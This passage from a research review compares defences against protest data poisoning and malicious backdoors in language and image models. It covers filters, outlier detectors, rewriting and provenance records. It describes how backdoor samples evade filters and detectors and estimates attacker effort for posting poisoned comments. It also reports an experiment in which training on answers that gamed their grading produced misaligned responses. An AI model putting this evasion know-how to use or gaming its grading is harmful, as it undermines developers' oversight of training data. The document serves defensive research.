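|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 445 | −3.4 points | 0.0 |
| TrojanPuzzle | 180 | 0.0 | −3.3 to 0.0 |
| SUDO | 2,000 | +4.6 | −5.9 to +6.4 |

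A negative number means the poison survived less often than the clean text. A filter that reliably separated the two would produce a gap close to 100 points, but no gap here exceeded 6.4. In some of the SUDO tests, the poison survived more often than the clean text.

The 3.4-point loss for film reviews came entirely from a perplexity filter, because a rare word makes a sentence less predictable. Public pipelines don't include this filter. A developer might add one to remove the nonsense from crawler traps, which would also catch about 15 of the 445 reviews. The filter would probably do better against backdoor documents that turn into gibberish after the trigger, like those in the 250-document experiment, but Zhang and colleagues did not test any such documents.

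The three attacks consist of short reviews, code files and conversations rather than web pages. Developers would normally use this kind of data after pretraining. The test therefore shows that adding a trigger and a response hardly affects these filters, but not how many poisoned web pages would reach a pretraining dataset.

### Poison in public comments

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues estimated that number for one route, comments that an attacker posts on other people's websites. They multiplied three probabilities:

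P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page passes the filters)

They found comments on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl archive. To avoid posting anything on real sites, they replaced the comments in stored copies of the pages with short planted texts. Text extraction kept 71.9% of these, and 5.5% of the resulting pages passed the filters for Olmo 3's web data:

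3.4% × 71.9% × 5.5% = 0.13%

(The paper's introduction gives 0.15%.) The filters work in stages. Rules about form kept 28.8% of the pages, language checks kept 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier kept 47.1% of what was left. Removing duplicates made no difference.

The 5.5% survival rate was not significantly lower than the 7.2% for pages with their original comments, so it does not show that the filters are a good defence. They were rejecting the pages for reasons other than the poisoned comments. The filters score a whole document, and the comment is only a small part of it. This may also explain why survival did not improve significantly when a language model repeatedly revised the comments using feedback from the filters.

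The 0.13% estimate is probably too high, because it counts every page with comments, whether or not a stranger could post there. In the researchers' breakdown by platform, about 23% of pages with comments had a form that anyone could use without an account. Counting only those would lower the estimate to about 0.03%. An attacker who wanted 250 documents in the dataset would then have to try about 820,000 pages instead of 190,000, and spam filters and moderators would raise that number further. Graf and colleagues consider an effort of this size feasible with automated posting.

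To test whether planted comments would change a model, they also trained five models from scratch on web text mixed with short passages that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. The passages contained no trigger, so this was a false-belief attack, not a backdoor. The table shows how much more often the poisoned models preferred the favoured company than clean models of the same size did, when poison made up 0.1% of the training tokens.

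| Model size (parameters) | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +18.6 points | +7.4 points |
| 150 million | +20.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +19.6 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +20.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +19.0 | +2.6 |

Instruction tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning, removed most of the poison's effect even though it wasn't intended to. Less than 15% of the effect remained in the two largest models. With a hundredth as much poison, roughly 520,000 tokens, the largest model still shifted by 11.2 points before tuning but only 2.3 afterwards.

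This is encouraging, but it may not apply to backdoors. The agent backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted was more effective in larger models and survived all later training. False beliefs can also persist, as an earlier experiment found in finished chatbots with up to 7 billion parameters.

### Rewriting the text

Graf and colleagues tested how rewriting affects poison by having GPT-4o-mini paraphrase documents one paragraph at a time. The documents contained four kinds of planted material.

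| Planted material | Documents | Survived rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | 257 | 1.2% |
| Repeated instructions after a trigger | 310 | 1.0% |
| Trigger for harmful answers | 300 | 6.7% |
| False claim with no trigger | 300 | 65.3% |

In the third case, the harmful answer survived in 70.0% of documents, but usually without its trigger, so a model could not learn to connect the two.

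Rewriting therefore worked much better against these backdoors than against false claims, which are closer to what Poison Fountain's text contains. A model asked for good prose drops a meaningless string, but it can write good prose without correcting a fluent error. The triggers in this test were artificial, though, and one made of ordinary-looking text, like the more successful of the two that Hu and colleagues used, might survive more often. Nobody appears to have measured this.

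### Duplicate removal

Duplicate removal won't necessarily work better against backdoor samples than against Poison Fountain's one-off errors, even though backdoor samples have to be consistent. A model can learn the link between a trigger and a response from documents that are otherwise different, as one did from those Hu and colleagues wrote.

The closest measurement comes from *Poisoned-MRAG* (2025), which examines attacks on a database that a model consults when answering questions. Removing exact duplicate images greatly weakened an attack that reused the same poisoned image, but had no effect on one in which every image was different. The same would presumably be true of training data, though developers also look for near-copies there and so might catch somewhat more.

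### Tool fingerprints

A detector such as LightShed depends on examples from a public tool, so one trained on Nightshade images would catch a private trigger only by luck.

A developer who had already found a few backdoor samples could use them to look for more. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small pictures, 500 of them poisoned. An expert is assumed to have checked only 22 pictures, two poisoned and 20 clean. SAGE compares every other picture with these 22 and calculates:

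poison score = total similarity weight of the poisoned examples ÷ total similarity weight of all 22 examples

The weights rise steeply with similarity, so the closest examples dominate the result. SAGE removes any picture with a score of at least 0.5.

It did very well against attacks that have no trigger and make a model misclassify one chosen picture. In every test it found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned pictures, while removing between 769 and 995 pictures in total. Its results against four clean-label backdoors were weaker:

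| Backdoor attack | Success without a defence | Success after SAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91.2% | 13.1% |
| Wicked-BadNets | 89.7% | 27.2% |
| Wicked-SIG | 93.7% | 34.0% |
| Wicked-Blended | 93.8% | 46.2% |

The attack still worked a third of the time even when the defence started with two confirmed poisoned samples, which is a serious problem. Finding such samples may be the hardest part. Han and colleagues cite a study in which 48 professional annotators missed more than 86% of poisoned pictures whose labels were correct.

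### Image-text alignment

Many image backdoors use dirty-label poison. The attacker adds a trigger, such as a small patch, to pictures of different things and gives them all captions about the same object. A picture of a deer is a poor match for a caption about a banana, so an alignment filter has something to detect.

In *When Modalities Fail to Tango*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested an alignment filter against nine attacks on CC3M, a public set of about three million image-caption pairs, with 0.5% of the pairs poisoned. They measured AUROC, the probability that a random poisoned pair gets a more suspicious score than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The filter scored above 0.99 on seven attacks, but only 0.79 on a clean-label attack, in which the captions were accurate.

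Even on the easier attacks, some poisoned pairs matched well enough to look normal. The developer would have had to discard an average of 45.8% of the clean pairs to catch every poisoned one. Catching almost all of them may not be enough. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, a set of three million pairs contains 15,000 poisoned ones. A filter that caught 98% of those would leave 300, about as many as earlier researchers needed to plant a backdoor in a dataset of that size.

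The alignment filter is still more useful against these backdoors than against Nightshade images. In tests by Nightshade's makers, it found fewer than half of those images.

Replacing captions with machine-written ones should also work better here than it does against Nightshade. A captioning program would probably describe the deer as a deer, which would break the link between the trigger and the banana. This is an inference from how the attacks work, and replacing captions would not help against clean-label backdoors.

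### Outlier detection in images

CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with text, places similar pictures close together in its feature space. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) found that backdoor samples end up in sparse neighbourhoods, far from clean pictures. The trigger is a strong enough signal to separate them from pictures with similar content.

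To use this, a developer first trains a CLIP model on the suspect data. The detector then draws random batches of 2,048 samples and finds the 16 nearest neighbours of each picture. One of the scores it can calculate is the simplified local outlier factor, or SLOF:

SLOF(q) = average, over the k nearest neighbours o, of d(q) ÷ d(o)

Here q is the picture under test, k is the number of neighbours, and d is the distance from a picture to its own k-th nearest neighbour. An ordinary dog photograph might have a d of 0.32 and neighbours with a d of 0.30, so it would score about 1.1. A backdoor sample with a d of 0.90 and neighbours with a d of 0.30 would score 3. A related score, DAO, also adjusts for how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance.

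The method benefits from poison being rare. If 0.01% of the data is poisoned, a batch of 1,024 that contains one backdoor sample has a 90% chance of containing no others, so the sample's nearest neighbours are all clean pictures some distance away. At much higher rates, backdoor samples become one another's neighbours and the area around them is no longer sparse. Huang and colleagues measured this using a patch as the trigger:

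| Share of data poisoned | Neighbours (k) | AUROC of SLOF |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 16 | 0.999 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 1.000 |
| 1% | 16 | 1.000 |
| 5% | 16 | 0.999 |
| 10% | 16 | 0.630 |
| 10% | 256 | 1.000 |

Poisoning 10% of a web dataset is unrealistic, and using more neighbours solved the problem anyway.

Across nine kinds of backdoor, SLOF scored at least 0.97 when the CLIP model used ResNet-50, an older type of image network. With a vision transformer, a newer type, its scores ranged from 0.71 to 0.98. Its score was lowest for the clean-label attack, which succeeded only 19% of the time on that network. Developers can avoid the lower scores by cleaning the data with the older network and then training whatever model they want.

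The researchers also removed the 10% of pairs with the highest DAO scores and trained new models on the rest. Six of eight backdoors then worked less than 1% of the time, and the other two worked 9.6% and 15.0% of the time. Accuracy on clean pictures changed by no more than one percentage point. But these models were only about 17% accurate to begin with, because they had trained on little data, so a commercial model might lose more accuracy.

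Training the first model took roughly 100 chip-hours, and scoring the 2.3 million CC3M pairs still available took about 15 minutes on four A100 graphics chips. At that rate, scoring 400 million pairs would take less than two days on the same chips.

Chen and colleagues compared DAO with their own detector, CASCADE, in the same nine-attack test. CASCADE first picks out the pairs whose image and caption match worst, then looks for other pairs with similar captions, because an attacker's captions tend to describe the same object. To catch all the poison, DAO wrongly flagged 7.9% of clean pairs and CASCADE 5.8%. Training on the pairs that CASCADE kept cut the attacks' average success rate from 80.4% to 0.1%. When the researchers designed attacks to evade CASCADE, its false positive rate rose to at most 11.4%.

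The gap between DAO and CASCADE is less certain than the large gap between both of them and plain alignment. Two of the AUROC scores that Chen and colleagues give for DAO are too low for its false positive rates. On one attack, DAO caught all the poison while flagging 2.1% of clean pairs. Its AUROC must then be at least 0.979, but the paper gives 0.953.

No published test seems to have applied these neighbourhood scores to Glaze or Nightshade images. Protected images might also be isolated if they are rare, but both tools shift an image's features towards those of a real style or object, so it could have many clean neighbours.

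### An accidental backdoor

Huang and colleagues also ran their detector on CC3M without adding any poison. The highest-scoring pictures included many copies of a notice that an image was no longer available, and a group of similar pictures that all had the caption "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon". That group contained 798 pictures, about 0.03% of the dataset and three times the share that can plant a backdoor in CLIP.

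To test whether models had learned this as a trigger, the researchers searched for a pattern that would make CLIP connect any picture with the cake caption, using their own model and a public one from the OpenCLIP project. When they added the patterns to unrelated test pictures, their model chose the cake caption 92.4% of the time and the public model chose it 98.9% of the time. The public model was trained on CC12M, a larger dataset that presumably contains similar pictures.

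A search like this can produce a working pattern even when there is no backdoor. As a check, the researchers ran it twice on their own model for "great white shark", and the patterns worked 45.4% and 13.1% of the time. The cake result is well above both, but the comparison isn't quite fair, because the cake search started from a picture of the cake and the shark searches started from random values.

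Nobody is known to have planted these pictures, but they passed the dataset's own filters and were used to train a model that anyone could download. A check for repeated captions might have found them sooner, so removing duplicates can help when a backdoor is accidental or carelessly made.

### Outlier detection in text

Methods for text are less developed. *GradSentry* (2026) calculates how each training sample would change a language model's parameters and how evenly that change spreads over directions. The change spread more evenly for poisoned samples than for clean ones, and removing the poisoned samples preserved the model's normal performance.

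The tests covered only supervised fine-tuning, and the paper says pretraining needs further study. Calculating the change for one document takes about as much computation as training on it once, so doing this for a whole pretraining corpus could double the computation needed for training, unless a much smaller model gave equally good results.

*Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues, 2025) proves that any poisoning that works must leave a statistical trace, and provides a test that runs in a reasonable time. In experiments on small image datasets, the test's error rates were close to those of the best existing methods. But the proof guarantees only that the test does better than guessing, and it assumes that the data source was clean at some earlier point. That may be true of a fixed list of images whose files someone later replaced,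 but a new web crawl has no clean earlier version.

Some poison may also look harmless when each sample is checked on its own. *AI Integrity* (2026), a report on defending AI systems against backdoors, lists disguised poison as an open problem and says that no known technique detects certain kinds of it. A dataset that passes every filter could therefore still contain a backdoor.

### Correctness checks

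No one seems to have tested whether fact-checking text or running code catches backdoor samples, so the only evidence of how well these filters would work is what the samples contain.

Almost any content check would catch a document that turns into gibberish, but a document that switches from accurate English to accurate German contains no error. Hu and colleagues' poison documents read like routine technical notes, and a fact-checker might find nothing in them to dispute. Tests of code show whether a program does its job, but a program that passes can still be insecure. A checker would also need to look for dangerous content, which is a different task from finding false content and would need its own testing.

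Correctness checks are most likely to help against an attacker who repeats a false claim. They would also help most against coordinated protesters who do this, because both would leave the same error on many pages.

### Provenance

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on backdoors, recommends that organisations vet their data sources, continuously record where their data comes from and look for signs that someone has taken over a trusted source. These checks do not depend on what a sample contains, so they can work against both protest poison and backdoors.

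How much these records help depends on their type. A blocklist of crawler traps and poisoned feeds is useful only against those tools. File hashes work against anyone who replaces a listed image, whatever their motive. Neither would stop a poisoned comment on a reputable website.

Graf and colleagues suggest treating comments differently from a page's main text. Developers could strip out comments before extracting the text, or filter them separately. They could also give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, and compare copies of a page from different crawls to find newly added comments. The researchers did not test these measures. Removing all comments would also discard useful material, such as corrections and answers to questions.

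### Which investments carry over

The table compares the defences. "Measured" means that someone tested the defence on that kind of poison, though often on a small dataset.

| Defence | What it detects or changes | Effect on protest poison | Effect on malicious backdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface quality rules | Unusual form or layout | Remove most trap pages but little poisoned code (measured) | Almost none in paired tests (measured) |
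| Duplicate removal | Repeated content | Removes pages that a trap reuses (measured) | Removes identical samples but not varied ones (measured only in a retrieval database) |
| Tool fingerprints | Traces of a known tool | Find nearly all Nightshade images (measured) | None for an unknown method (inferred); partial once a few samples are known (measured) |
| Image-text alignment | Captions that do not fit | Finds under half of Nightshade images (measured) | Strong if captions are wrong, weaker if they are accurate (measured) |
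| Outlier detection | Isolated samples | Untested for neighbourhood scores | Strong for most image attacks (measured); untested for text pretraining |
| Correctness checks | False claims and faulty code | Find many errors but also flag sound text (measured) | Probably limited to gibberish and false claims (inferred) |
| Rewriting text | Changes the wording | Keeps most false claims (measured) | Removes most artificial triggers (measured) |
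| Provenance | Unknown, altered or untrusted sources | Blocks known traps and feeds (inferred) | Blocks replaced files, but not content that was poisoned from the start (inferred) |

A developer who responds to protest poisoning in the easiest way, by training a Nightshade detector and blocking the known feeds, gets almost no protection against backdoors. Better rules about page layout would not help much either.

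Better provenance records would most clearly help with both problems. Rewriting text and replacing captions would also help with both, and may be more useful against backdoors than against the protest material that prompted them. Correctness checks are harder to justify as a defence against both, since they are expensive and their effect on backdoors is mostly unknown.

Outlier detection has the best results against image backdoors, but protest poisoning gives developers little reason to build it. LightShed already finds Nightshade images with far fewer false alarms than outlier detection does, so a company concerned only with protected images could use LightShed alone.

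## Could protest poisoning make malicious backdoors harder to find?

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that puts protest poison and a malicious backdoor in the same training set. Researchers mostly study the two separately. *Unlearnable Examples Detection via Iterative Filtering* (2024), for example, is about detecting images altered so that models learn little from them, and calls backdoor detection a "similar but different task".

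The most closely related evidence suggests that protest text is far too rare to hide a backdoor. It is less certain whether images poisoned in protest could hide one, because nobody has counted them. How developers respond to the poisoning may matter more than the poison, since some ways of hardening a model can make backdoors easier to plant.

### Crowded alarms

Suppose a developer has a billion documents, of which 250 belong to a malicious backdoor and 100,000 are protest material. A detector that flags 90% of both kinds and 0.1% of clean documents would flag 225 malicious documents, 90,000 protest documents and about 999,900 clean ones. Of the flagged documents, 0.0206% would be malicious, compared with 0.0225% without any protest material.

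The protest documents give reviewers about 9% more to read, but most of what they read comes from the million clean documents. The table shows the same calculation for other amounts of protest material and for a detector with a much lower false positive rate.

| Protest documents | Malicious share of flagged items, 0.1% false positives | Malicious share of flagged items, 0.001% false positives |
|---|---|---|
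| 0 | 0.0225% | 2.20% |
| 53 | 0.0225% | 2.19% |
| 100,000 | 0.0206% | 0.22% |
| 1.1 million | 0.0113% | 0.02% |

With the original detector, halving the malicious share would take about 1.1 million protest documents. Crowding matters more when the detector is better. At a false positive rate of 0.001%, adding 100,000 protest documents would mean reviewers had to read about 445 documents for each malicious one, up from about 45.

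The second row is the realistic one for text. FineWeb's filters would keep an estimated 53 protest pages from the crawls of early 2026, in a dataset of roughly this size. The calculation also assumes that a backdoor detector flags protest material as readily as backdoors, which is often untrue. For example, a perplexity filter would pass most of Poison Fountain's fluent text without raising an alarm.

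For images, the earlier illustrative estimates ranged from 0.004% to 4.5% of a large raw dataset, or 40,000 to 45 million images in a billion. The lower number would add about 4% to the flagged items. The higher number would cut the malicious share of flagged items from 0.0225% to about 0.0005%, which is too low for manual review to work.

A developer could reduce this problem by removing protected images first. Martin and colleagues tested a trained detector that flagged 93.8% of Nightshade images and all images protected with both Nightshade and Glaze, but only 50.0% of those protected with Glaze alone. The LightShed paper reports a detection rate of 99.98%. A detector that caught 93.8% of the 45 million images would miss nearly 2.8 million, while one that caught 99.98% would miss only 9,000. Crowding is therefore a serious risk for images only if protected images are very common and the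 developer has a poor detector for them.

### When odd samples become common

Many detectors look for samples that differ from the rest of the data. If much of the data is odd, a backdoor might stand out less.

Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2024) ran the closest test of this in *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks*. They planted seven backdoors at once in CIFAR-10 and six in a set of traffic-sign pictures, poisoning about 8% of the first dataset and 10% of the second. The models learned all the backdoors reasonably well and lost little accuracy on clean pictures.

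Against the six existing defences tested, the attacks still succeeded an average of 64.5% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 84.3% on the traffic signs. One of the defences, Neural Cleanse, can miss backdoors when many classes have them, because its baseline shifts. For each class of picture, it searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model put any picture in that class, and it flags classes whose pattern is far smaller than the median. For example, if a normal class needs a pattern of size 100 and a backdoored class needs one of size 20, the median is 100 when one class in ten is backdoored, and that class stands out. When seven are backdoored, the median falls to 20, so their patterns are no longer smaller than the median and none is flagged.

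One backdoor even seemed to benefit from the others. A single-pixel trigger failed completely when it was the only attack on the traffic signs, but worked more than 90% of the time alongside the other attacks.

Alex and colleagues then built a defence for this situation. It records how the model's error on each picture changes during training, compares this with the changes for 250 trusted clean pictures, and discards the 40% of the data that differs most. Average attack success fell to 8.0% on CIFAR-10 and 10.3% on the traffic signs, with a small loss of accuracy. Few developers would want to discard 40% of their data, but the result shows that a defence can use trusted data instead of assuming that poison is rare.

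These experiments are a poor model of protest poisoning. All the competing samples were backdoors, so each attack gave Neural Cleanse another class with an unusually small pattern. Protest tools plant no triggers, so they might not change the median pattern size. The share of poisoned data in the experiments was also far above any measured level of protest text.

Other work has found that several attackers can interfere with one another. Datta, Martinovic and colleagues (2021), in *Widen The Backdoor To Let More Attackers In*, gave independent attackers different triggers but the same target class. On CIFAR-10, a lone attacker succeeded 85.0% of the time. With two attackers, the rates were 45.3% and 49.4%, and with five they ranged from 3.3% to 18.3%. Part of this fall may have come from each attacker having fewer samples as their number grew, because together they always supplied 60% of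 the data. *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere* (2024) tested up to ten independent attackers and found that triggers can both coexist and interfere, so adding more poison does not reliably help a backdoor.

For web-scale image data, better evidence comes from the outlier detector that Huang and colleagues built for CLIP. It works because backdoor samples have few close neighbours. As the researchers added more poison, the distance from a backdoor sample to its neighbours shrank, while the distances for clean images hardly changed. More samples with the same trigger therefore make the detector less effective, but unrelated oddities elsewhere in the data should matter much less. When the researchers used three triggers, each with its own target, the detector's SLOF score still had an AUROC of 0.987 with the older image network and 0.862 with the newer one.

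Protected images could interfere with detection if they lay close to the backdoor samples. In the earlier example, a backdoor sample had a neighbour distance of 0.90, its neighbours had distances of 0.30, and its score was 3. If protected images with distances of 0.90 replaced half of those neighbours, the score would fall to 2, which is still well above the 1.1 of an ordinary picture. Even that drop would require a dense concentration of protected images near the backdoor sample.

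Developers should still be careful about reusing a threshold from one dataset on another. *ASSET* (2023) found that existing detectors' performance varied a lot with the type of attack and the share of the data that was poisoned.

### Contaminated reference data

Some detectors compare new samples with a set that the developer believes to be clean, and very little poison in that set can make them ineffective. Han and colleagues cite tests in which the performance of five such defences collapsed when less than 1% of the reference set was poison. One poisoned picture among 100 made a detector that analyses image frequencies perform worse than guessing. *How to Sift Out a Clean Data Subset* (2022) points out that many defences assume a clean reference set is available, although stealthy poison could be included in it by mistake.

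Developers face a related problem when they fit the detector directly to the suspect data. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) explains that sensitive detectors tend to overfit such data and can accept a tight group of poison samples as normal, while less sensitive detectors miss finer irregularities. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) similarly explains that an attacker can place poisoned points near one another to evade detectors that assume poison lies far from clean data.

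It is doubtful that protest material would do the same damage, because the contamination in these cases was the kind of poison the detector was meant to find. A reference set with a few Nightshade images might train a detector to accept Nightshade images, but those images would not include an attacker's trigger.

The chance of contamination also depends on how common protest material is. If 0.004% of the images in a dataset were protected, a developer who drew 250 reference images at random would have about a 1% chance of getting any protected ones. If 4.5% were protected, the developer would get about 11. For text, where protest pages make up perhaps one document in 25 million, the risk is negligible.

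A developer may also be able to extract a clean enough reference set from poisoned data. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) used a CLIP model to do this and then ran defences that normally need trusted data. The defences succeeded in 35 test cases with the extracted set and in 23 with a guaranteed clean set equal to 5% of the data. The extracted set was larger, which probably explains much of the improvement.

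### Side effects of hardening a model

A developer can respond to Glaze and Nightshade by making the model less sensitive to small pixel changes. The standard method is adversarial training:

minimise, over the model's parameters θ, the sum of max Loss(x + δ, y; θ), with |δ| ≤ ε

For each picture x with label y, adversarial training searches for the small change δ, of size at most ε, that would most mislead the model. It then adjusts the parameters so that the model gives the right answer anyway. *Leveraging Imperfect Restoration for Data Availability Attack* (Huang, Styborski and colleagues, 2024) describes this as an effective countermeasure to images altered to stop models learning from them, but one that takes a lot of computation. The paper adds that compressing the pictures can work about as well.

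Weng, Lee and Wu, in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* (2020), found that adversarial training can make backdoors easier to plant. They added a small sticker to 5% of the training pictures and left the labels correct. The table shows how often the sticker later triggered the wrong answer.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 17.2% | 67.2% |
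| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 64.1% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet (larger photographs) | 3.9% | 65.4% |

Their explanation is that adversarial training teaches a model to ignore fragile details and rely on bold patterns. A sticker that always appears with the same label is a bold pattern, so a model trained this way learns it more readily. According to a meta-review from NeurIPS (2020), the conference that accepted the paper, this describes the finding better than a general trade-off between two kinds of robustness does.

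Weng and colleagues also tested two methods for finding poison in the training data. On ImageNet, both found all of it with ordinary training but only about half with adversarial training. This drop can't be attributed to adversarial training alone, because the type of poison also differed. The ordinary model was trained on wrongly labelled poison, and the adversarially trained model on correctly labelled poison, which is usually harder to find.

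In the same comparison, repairing the finished model worked better if it had been hardened. After repair, a large watermark still triggered the wrong answer 39.8% of the time in the ordinary ImageNet model but only 4.0% in the hardened one. A developer who hardens a model might therefore find fewer backdoor samples but remove more of the backdoor by repairing the model afterwards.

Later studies show that the result depends on the type of hardening. Gao, Wu and colleagues called the earlier findings incomplete in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* (2022). On CIFAR-10, a sticker-like trigger became more effective as ε increased to 12/255, where it worked every time. At 16/255 it almost stopped working, but the model was only about 70% accurate on clean pictures.

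Gao and colleagues got better results by training the model on pictures whose pixels had moved slightly instead of changing colour. This nearly eliminated sticker triggers at about 85% accuracy, but it did little against a trigger blended into the whole picture, which ordinary adversarial training worked well against. Combining the two methods cut the average success of seven attacks from 97.2% to 2.4%, but accuracy on clean pictures fell from 94.4% to 81.6%.

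In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021), adversarial training alone kept the backdoor's success rate between 0% and 5% at poisoning levels where the rate reached 100% with ordinary training. However, according to *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024), several other papers found that hardening a model against some adversarial attacks may make it more vulnerable to backdoors.

Developers can also train the model itself to resist poison. In *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021) split each small batch of training pictures in two. They altered one part so that training on it would make the model misclassify the other, then trained the model on both parts with the correct labels. This gradually made the model less sensitive to poison. The defence worked against targeted poison and backdoors, even when attackers adapted to it, and reduced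 accuracy less than standard adversarial training did.

This does not contradict the results of Weng and colleagues, who hardened their models against changes made to a picture after training. A developer who wants protection from both problems should therefore train against poison and test the hardened model for backdoors.

One developer's decision is enough to trigger this mechanism, however little protest material there is. But all these experiments used image classifiers, and most developers would probably be deterred from full adversarial training by the loss of accuracy, which fell from 72.4% to 55.5% in the ImageNet test by Weng and colleagues. A more practical response to Nightshade is a feature extractor that small pixel changes barely affect, like the one Lee and colleagues trained. Nobody appears to have tested whether an image generator built on such an extractor is easier to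 backdoor.

### How clean data can strengthen a backdoor

*Homeopathic Learning* shows that mixing a little leftover poison with more clean data can make the poison more harmful in fine-tuning, though developers might expect enough clean data to make it harmless.

In the main experiment, researchers told a language model with 8 billion parameters to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A copy of the model fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary number lists for other users, the copy answered in German 72.0% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

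Longer training does not explain this. Training on the 5,000 poisoned lists for the same number of steps produced no German, and training on 20 times as many poisoned lists without clean data produced at most 4.0% German.

The paper's explanation is that poison alone does not tell the model what to associate with German. Every example contains both the task (number lists) and the trigger (Michael), and the model tends to credit the task. Clean number lists without Michael rule out the task, leaving the trigger. A simple regression model expresses this as:

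L = 1 ÷ (1 + c/P + c/(a + qN))

L is how strongly the trigger produces the behaviour, P is the number of poisoned examples and N is the number of clean ones. The value of q runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for data that matches the poison except for the trigger and the behaviour. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively.

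With the paper's illustrative values of 50 for a and 1,500 for c, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give an L of 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises L to 76%.

The effect of adding clean data depends on its type. In another test, the poison was a set of answers that gamed their grading criteria, paired with a system prompt telling the model that its only goal was to pass the grading script. After training on the poison alone, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time when given that prompt. The rate rose to 15.7% when the training data also included clean answers to the same kind of task, but was 6.0% when it included mathematics problems instead.

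Partial cleaning can therefore backfire if a small dataset is mostly poisoned. With 30,000 number lists, the German backdoor failed when all were poisoned and was strongest, at 58.7%, when 30% were poisoned. A developer who replaced 70% of a fully poisoned set with clean lists would have created the backdoor.

Removing poison still helps when clean data is already plentiful. In the formula, with 100,000 clean examples, cutting the poisoned ones from 5,000 to 500 lowers L from 76% to 25%. Increasing the clean examples to a million barely changes L. A filter that removes protest pages from a web crawl makes the remaining data slightly cleaner, which should have almost no effect on L.

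In the experiments, further clean data weakened the backdoor once a training batch contained fewer than one poisoned example on average. A web dataset with 250 backdoor documents would average far fewer than one per batch. The language-model experiments covered only fine-tuning of two fairly small models, not pretraining.

This result means that a developer who trains a test model on a suspicious batch alone and sees nothing unusual cannot conclude that the batch is safe. The test should include clean data of the same kind. Removing whatever distinguishes the batch could also help, since the German backdoor disappeared in all nine settings where the researchers took out the names. But a developer usually does not know which feature is the trigger.

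### Marks that prove a model used someone's data

Some creators hide a signal in their pictures and later check a model's output for it, to get evidence that a company trained on their work. This is not protest poisoning, because the model is meant to learn normally, but the signal can resemble a backdoor to a filter.

The resemblance is closest in EnTruth, which *SpectralCanary* (Ho, Satheesh and colleagues, 2026) compares with its own method. EnTruth adds pictures with a repeated template to a collection and puts a trigger phrase in their captions. A model trained on the collection learns to connect the phrase with the template. An attacker would plant a backdoor in the same way, but for a different purpose. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* also notes that backdoors can serve as watermarks.

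SpectralCanary needs no trigger. The owner chooses one secret picture and blends a little of its broad light-and-dark structure into every image in the collection. At the default strength of 2%, if the lowest-frequency value is 100 in the original image and 150 in the secret picture, it becomes 101 in the marked image. A model fine-tuned on these images reproduces the signal in its output for ordinary prompts, and a small classifier tests for it. In tests on cartoon characters, the classifier detected 91.1% of images from models trained on marked data, at a false positive rate of 1%.

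Ho and colleagues also tested what happens when a developer processes the pictures before training. They judged each model from 30 generated images, and guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Method | Processing before training | Accuracy, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Accuracy, Stable Diffusion 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EnTruth | None | 100.0% | 82.0% |
| EnTruth | New captions | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| EnTruth | Redrawn images | 100.0% | 90.0% |
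| SpectralCanary | None | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| SpectralCanary | New captions | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| SpectralCanary | Redrawn images | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Writing new captions removes EnTruth's trigger phrase, which suggests it would also weaken a malicious backdoor whose trigger is in the captions. Redrawing the images did not remove either mark, so a developer who redraws images to strip out Glaze may leave other hidden signals in place.

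Tracing marks don't necessarily make backdoors harder to remove, because a developer can discard both without telling them apart. But someone investigating a dataset might find the same hidden pattern in several hundred pictures, assume that an artist put it there, and leave it in. No such case seems to be on record, and nobody appears to have counted the marked images on the web. The sensible policy is to treat any unexplained link between a cue and an output as a possible attack until the mark's owner comes forward.

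### How protest could improve defences

Protest tools give developers real poisoned samples of known origin, which are useful for testing filters. These samples have already exposed weaknesses that also matter for backdoors. Zhang and colleagues, for example, set out to study online conflict over AI and the tools it produced, and their paired tests of backdoor samples and clean text provide some of the most direct evidence of how ordinary filters treat backdoors.

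Confirmed samples can also train a detector. Han and colleagues point out that investigating suspicious data yields verified examples of both clean and poisoned material, but existing defences use only the clean ones. Their method, SAGE, uses both, though a collection of Nightshade images would mainly help it find more Nightshade images.

Protest poison that works is also easier to notice than a backdoor. Geiping and colleagues observe that developers can measure a loss of general performance and adjust their training until it improves. If false text from a poisoned feed lowered a model's scores, the developer would have a reason to find out how it got in, and an attacker might be using the same route. But protest text is currently too rare to lower scores noticeably, so it is unlikely to prompt an investigation.

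The greatest potential benefit is better records of where training data comes from. A developer who kept a list of known feeds and also recorded who controls each source and when its content changed could notice an attacker taking over an expired domain. The list alone would not stop a backdoor.

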